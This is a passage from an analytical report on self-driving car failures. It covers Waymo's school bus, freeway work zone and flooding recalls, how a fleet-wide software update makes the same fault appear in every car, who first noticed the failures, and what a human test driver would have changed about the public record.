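The company also paused freeway service in its other markets. It had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause was still in place on November 20 (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*). California will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that its fixes work, and the DMV has given no date.

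California's April 2026 rules, which are new since the Cruise case, let the DMV restrict a company to certain roads, hours or weather, cap its fleet size, or require a human in the car, without taking away its whole permit. The DMV could therefore restrict Waymo over the freeway failures while its service continued on surface streets.

### Faults that every car shares

In both the school bus and the freeway recalls, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. That is normal for software but unusual for a mechanical part, which may be faulty in only some of the cars that have it. Because the cars share the defect, one unusual situation can make several of them fail on the same day. Waymo's filing and the DMV's statement give dates for 16 entries into freeway work zones, and all 16 happened on four days. The usual statistical assumption that failures are independent does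 not hold here.

A fleet-wide update can also introduce a fault that could not have appeared in the existing safety record. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before a software release caused them to pass stopped school buses.

The same fleet-wide updates make repairs fast. Waymo owns all the cars, so it did not have to ask owners to visit a dealer, and it finished installing each of the two updates in about two weeks. But the November freeway incidents showed that an update installed on every car does not necessarily work everywhere the cars drive.

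Waymo's recalls also have a similar technical pattern. In the school bus cases, the system responded to the bus before driving on. In the work zones, it sometimes prioritized another hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a third recall, of cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed but did not stop. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas later that month because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

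The system had often detected what mattered and then chosen the wrong action, so better sensors alone would not correct these errors. The software erred when a reasonable rule, such as "do not block a bus" or "stay clear of hazards," conflicted with another. Engineers who test each rule separately can miss such conflicts, and a researcher coding a short disengagement report would probably have classified them all as planning errors.

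### Who noticed first

Outsiders supplied much of the evidence in these cases. Cameras on Austin school buses recorded vehicles passing them illegally. A passenger publicly described the May work-zone incident the next day, and footage of the Highway Patrol incident spread widely before the DMV announced its restriction. During the power cut, anyone on the street could see the stranded cars.

Waymo found some of its own failures. It identified the first school bus case through its own monitoring, and its safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix work-zone entries on April 20, the day after most of them happened. For a company with detailed recordings from every car, detecting an event may be easier than judging how urgent it is. Waymo corrected the first cars six weeks after the first known school bus case.

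Outside evidence is also uneven. School buses have cameras because human drivers pass them illegally too, but few freeway work zones have comparable cameras. When a car fails on an empty road at night, its own records may be the only evidence. Cruise's paused video shows why a regulator may need those records in full, rather than the company's selection from them.

### What a test driver would have changed

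A test driver could probably have prevented much of the harm or disruption in each case, but intervening would have removed the clearest evidence of what the car would do alone.

| Case | What a test driver could have done | What the public records might have contained |
|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai's shutdown | Steered by hand after an alert | A disengagement due to a technology failure |
| Cruise's pedestrian crash | Kept the car still and got out to look | A collision that another driver had started |
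| San Francisco power cut | Driven through the dark junctions | Many disengagements on one day, or few if the company judged them routine |
| Stopped school buses | Held the brake until the stop arm folded in | Disengagements for an unwanted maneuver |
| Freeway work zones | Steered away from the closed lane | Disengagements near construction |

The Cruise entry illustrates the problem best. A test driver might not have avoided the first impact but would have had good reason to keep the car where it was. Cruise could then have kept testing without learning that its software might pull over while a person was trapped under the car. Its engineers would have had to let a simulation continue past the collision to discover this.

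Pony.ai's fault would have been easier to find with a driver on board, because the system shut itself off and the computer would have logged the shutdown. But the entry might have looked like dozens of other brief notes about positioning, with no indication that the same shutdown could cause a crash within 2.5 seconds.

Testing with a driver also provides little evidence of how well remote assistance will work. A person in the front seat can see whether a school bus has its lights on, and a hundred test drivers can cross a hundred junctions where the traffic lights are out without waiting for one another. Once the drivers leave, the fleet depends on the judgment of remote staff and on having enough of them. A company can test both before launch, but this requires separate tests, such as sending the staff many difficult requests at once.

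Waymo is testing on freeways again with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter. If a specialist steers away from a row of cones that the software was about to cross, the takeover will prevent a dangerous event and give Waymo's engineers useful data. In California, Waymo will report the takeover to the DMV only if the company counts the software's error as a system failure.
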